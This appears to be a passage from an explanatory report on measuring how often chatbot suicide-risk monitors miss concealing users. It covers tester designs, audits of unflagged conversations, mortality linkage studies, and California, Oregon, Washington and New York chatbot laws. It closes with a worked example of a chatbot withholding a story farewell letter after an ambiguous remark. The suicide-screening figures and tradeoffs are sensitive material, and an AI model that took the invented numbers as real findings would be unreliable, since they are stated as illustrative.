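A company can't tell how much the absence of a flag means unless it tries to count its missed cases. Each of the available methods finds only some of them:

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Testers who deny, hint or leave | How often the chatbot misses each behaviour | How common each behaviour is among real users |
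| Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations | Signs that were in the text but went unnoticed | People who wrote nothing revealing |
| Linking consenting users to later health or death records | Serious harm among people nobody flagged | Whether they had suicidal thoughts during the conversation |

Testers are the easiest to arrange. Some should deny suicidal thoughts when asked, some should only hint at them, and some should leave after the first safety question. Others should play people who say similar things but have no suicidal thoughts, such as a grieving widower or a crime writer. The company should publish separate results for open and concealing testers. Those results are estimates of s_o and s_h, whereas a single average would depend on how many testers of each kind the company used.

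Tests in which the user leaves are useful because they show what the person gets before leaving. NICE advises staff to check the safety of anyone who wants to leave before having a full assessment. A chatbot can't keep anyone in a conversation, but it can offer something useful at the start instead of after ten questions.

Reading unflagged conversations tests the monitor on real users, but it requires a large sample. If 30 of the 100 missed people in the invented example left hints that a careful reader would notice, a random sample of 500 of the 9,410 unflagged users would include only one or two of them. If reviewers found none in that sample, the 9,410 could still include up to about 56 such people, at the 95% confidence level.

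Reviewers could find more cases by concentrating on people who scored just below the threshold or left straight after a safety question. They would need to weight the results to correct for this focus, or the estimated miss rate would be too high. They would also be reading the private conversations of people the system had not flagged. Users who learned about the audits might conceal more, so a company should ask permission or remove names, and keep the sample small.

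Hospitals have also checked whether screening happened. *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* describes how ED-SAFE researchers compared medical charts with patients' accounts. They counted a screening question as properly asked only if the patient confirmed it. A chatbot's logs record the exact question but don't show whether the user read it or closed the window first.

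Later death records can reveal risk in people who never mentioned suicide. *Association of Suicide and Other Mortality With Emergency Department Presentation* (Goldman-Mellor, Olfson and colleagues, 2019) examined deaths among 648,646 Californian emergency patients within a year of their visit. Compared with similar people in the general population, the suicide rate was 31.4 times as high among patients who came in with suicidal ideation and 1.9 times as high among those who came for reasons other than self-harm or suicidal ideation. Some of the second group may have been hiding suicidal thoughts, while others may have developed them months later.

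Chatbot companies would need very large numbers of volunteers to do the same, because there might be only about 100 suicides a year among even a million users. People who agree to share their medical records may also be less likely to conceal things, so the study could underestimate how many cases the chatbot misses. Including self-harm treated in hospital would add cases, but it wouldn't make the volunteers more representative.

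### What current laws require

Many of the new chatbot laws depend on what the user says. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a crisis referral "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025). But it also requires the company to have a protocol for preventing harmful content about suicide before it lets anyone use the chatbot, whether or not a user discloses anything. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, describes similar laws in Oregon and Washington, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

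| Law | Duties that depend on signs of risk | Duties that apply regardless |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Refer the user to a crisis service | Maintain and publish a safety protocol |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Refer the user, and do more if they keep expressing suicidal thoughts | Maintain a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and preventing encouragement |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Refer the user to a crisis service | Take reasonable steps to prevent descriptions or encouragement of self-harm |
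| California, Adam's Law | Notify a parent or connect a child to a helpline if the danger is credible and imminent | Determine ages or protect everyone as children; assess risks before release |

New York has also required companion chatbots to detect and address suicidal ideation since November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

Oregon's law imposes its strongest duty when users keep talking about suicide after a referral. That duty may not cover someone who turns down the crisis line and changes the subject, like the scripted user in Nepal's study. Washington's duty to prevent descriptions of self-harm works more like a bridge barrier, because it applies even if the user has a convincing cover story.

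Adam's Law also requires companies to determine users' ages or protect everyone. It deletes the provisions of California's SB 243 that gave minors extra protections only if the company knew they were minors. Under those provisions, a child who lied about their age could lose the protections, and a company had little reason to find out. The deletion appears to take effect in January 2027, six months before most of the replacement duties begin.

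The law gives companies more choice about alerts than some reports suggest. Lecher (2026) writes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text in GovBuddy lets a company either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. The company must not send a notification that would put the child at risk of serious harm, and it must tell the child that it is notifying the parent. If it learns that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable.

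OpenAI supports Adam's Law, but business groups had wanted changes. A California State Assembly analysis records complaints that the bill's duties were too prescriptive and would be disproportionately costly for start-ups. The final version exempts companies with yearly revenue below $500 million from the independent audits until 2032, so some smaller companion apps may go unaudited for years.

None of the four laws in the table requires a company to estimate how many cases it missed. From July 2027, SB 243 will make companies report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. A company whose chatbot detected 100 of 200 at-risk users could report the same number as one whose chatbot detected 100 of 1,000. The number could fall because fewer users were in distress, the detector got worse or more users hid their distress. The audits under Adam's Law must describe how companies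 tested their safeguards, and those tests would be a natural place to include testers who hide signs of distress.

### One user who says no

Suppose an adult asks a chatbot to write a farewell letter for a character in a short story. A few messages earlier, the user said their sister would have an easier life without them. That remark might be a joke, an expression of an ordinary bad mood or a hint of suicidal thoughts. The story might be real, or it might be a pretext for getting the user's own farewell letter.

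The chatbot refuses to give anyone details of suicide methods, so it doesn't need to decide whether the story is real before refusing. Before asking directly whether the user is having thoughts of suicide, it explains what would happen if they said yes, including who might see the conversation. The user says no, they are just tired and want to finish the story.

The chatbot accepts the answer politely but doesn't treat it as proof. It mentions once where to find help, then works on the plot and the character's feelings. It tells the user it won't write the letter for now, because the user could send it to a real sister. It also keeps a short factual note for a limited time. If another sign appears, it asks again in different words and checks whether anything has put the user off getting help. Two denials alone never trigger an alert.

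An example with invented numbers shows both kinds of error. In 1,000 conversations like this one, 100 of the users have suicidal thoughts, and 40 of those 100 say yes to the first question. The other 60 say no, as do all 900 users without suicidal thoughts, so 6% of the denials are false. Later, 30 of those 60 users and 45 of the 900 show a second sign. When the chatbot asks again, 12 of the 30 disclose their suicidal thoughts.

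| What the chatbot does after the first "no" | Effect on the 60 who conceal | Effect on the 900 who don't have suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Drops all its concerns | Nobody gets another chance to tell | No further interruption |
| Asks again after a second sign, as in this design | 30 get another question, and 12 disclose | 45 get an unnecessary question |
| Also alerts a contact after a second denial | The alerts cover 18 more people | 45 false alerts |
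| Alerts a contact after every first denial | The alerts cover all 60 | 900 false alerts |

Under this design, 52 of the 100 eventually tell the chatbot and 48 don't. Alerting a contact after a second denial would cover 18 of those 48, but 71% of the alerts would be false. Some of the 52 might also keep quiet if they knew about the policy. A developer who thought most of the 18 were in immediate danger might accept that tradeoff, but the policy is hard to justify when the only evidence is two ambiguous remarks and two denials.

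The safeguard also inconveniences the honest writers. All 900 answer a personal question they didn't need, 45 answer a second one, and they have to write the letter themselves or come back to it later. Some will find this patronising and use another chatbot. If many do, the developer could have the chatbot write the letter after a first denial and withhold it only after a second sign. More honest writers would then get the letter, but so would some of the 60 who answered falsely.
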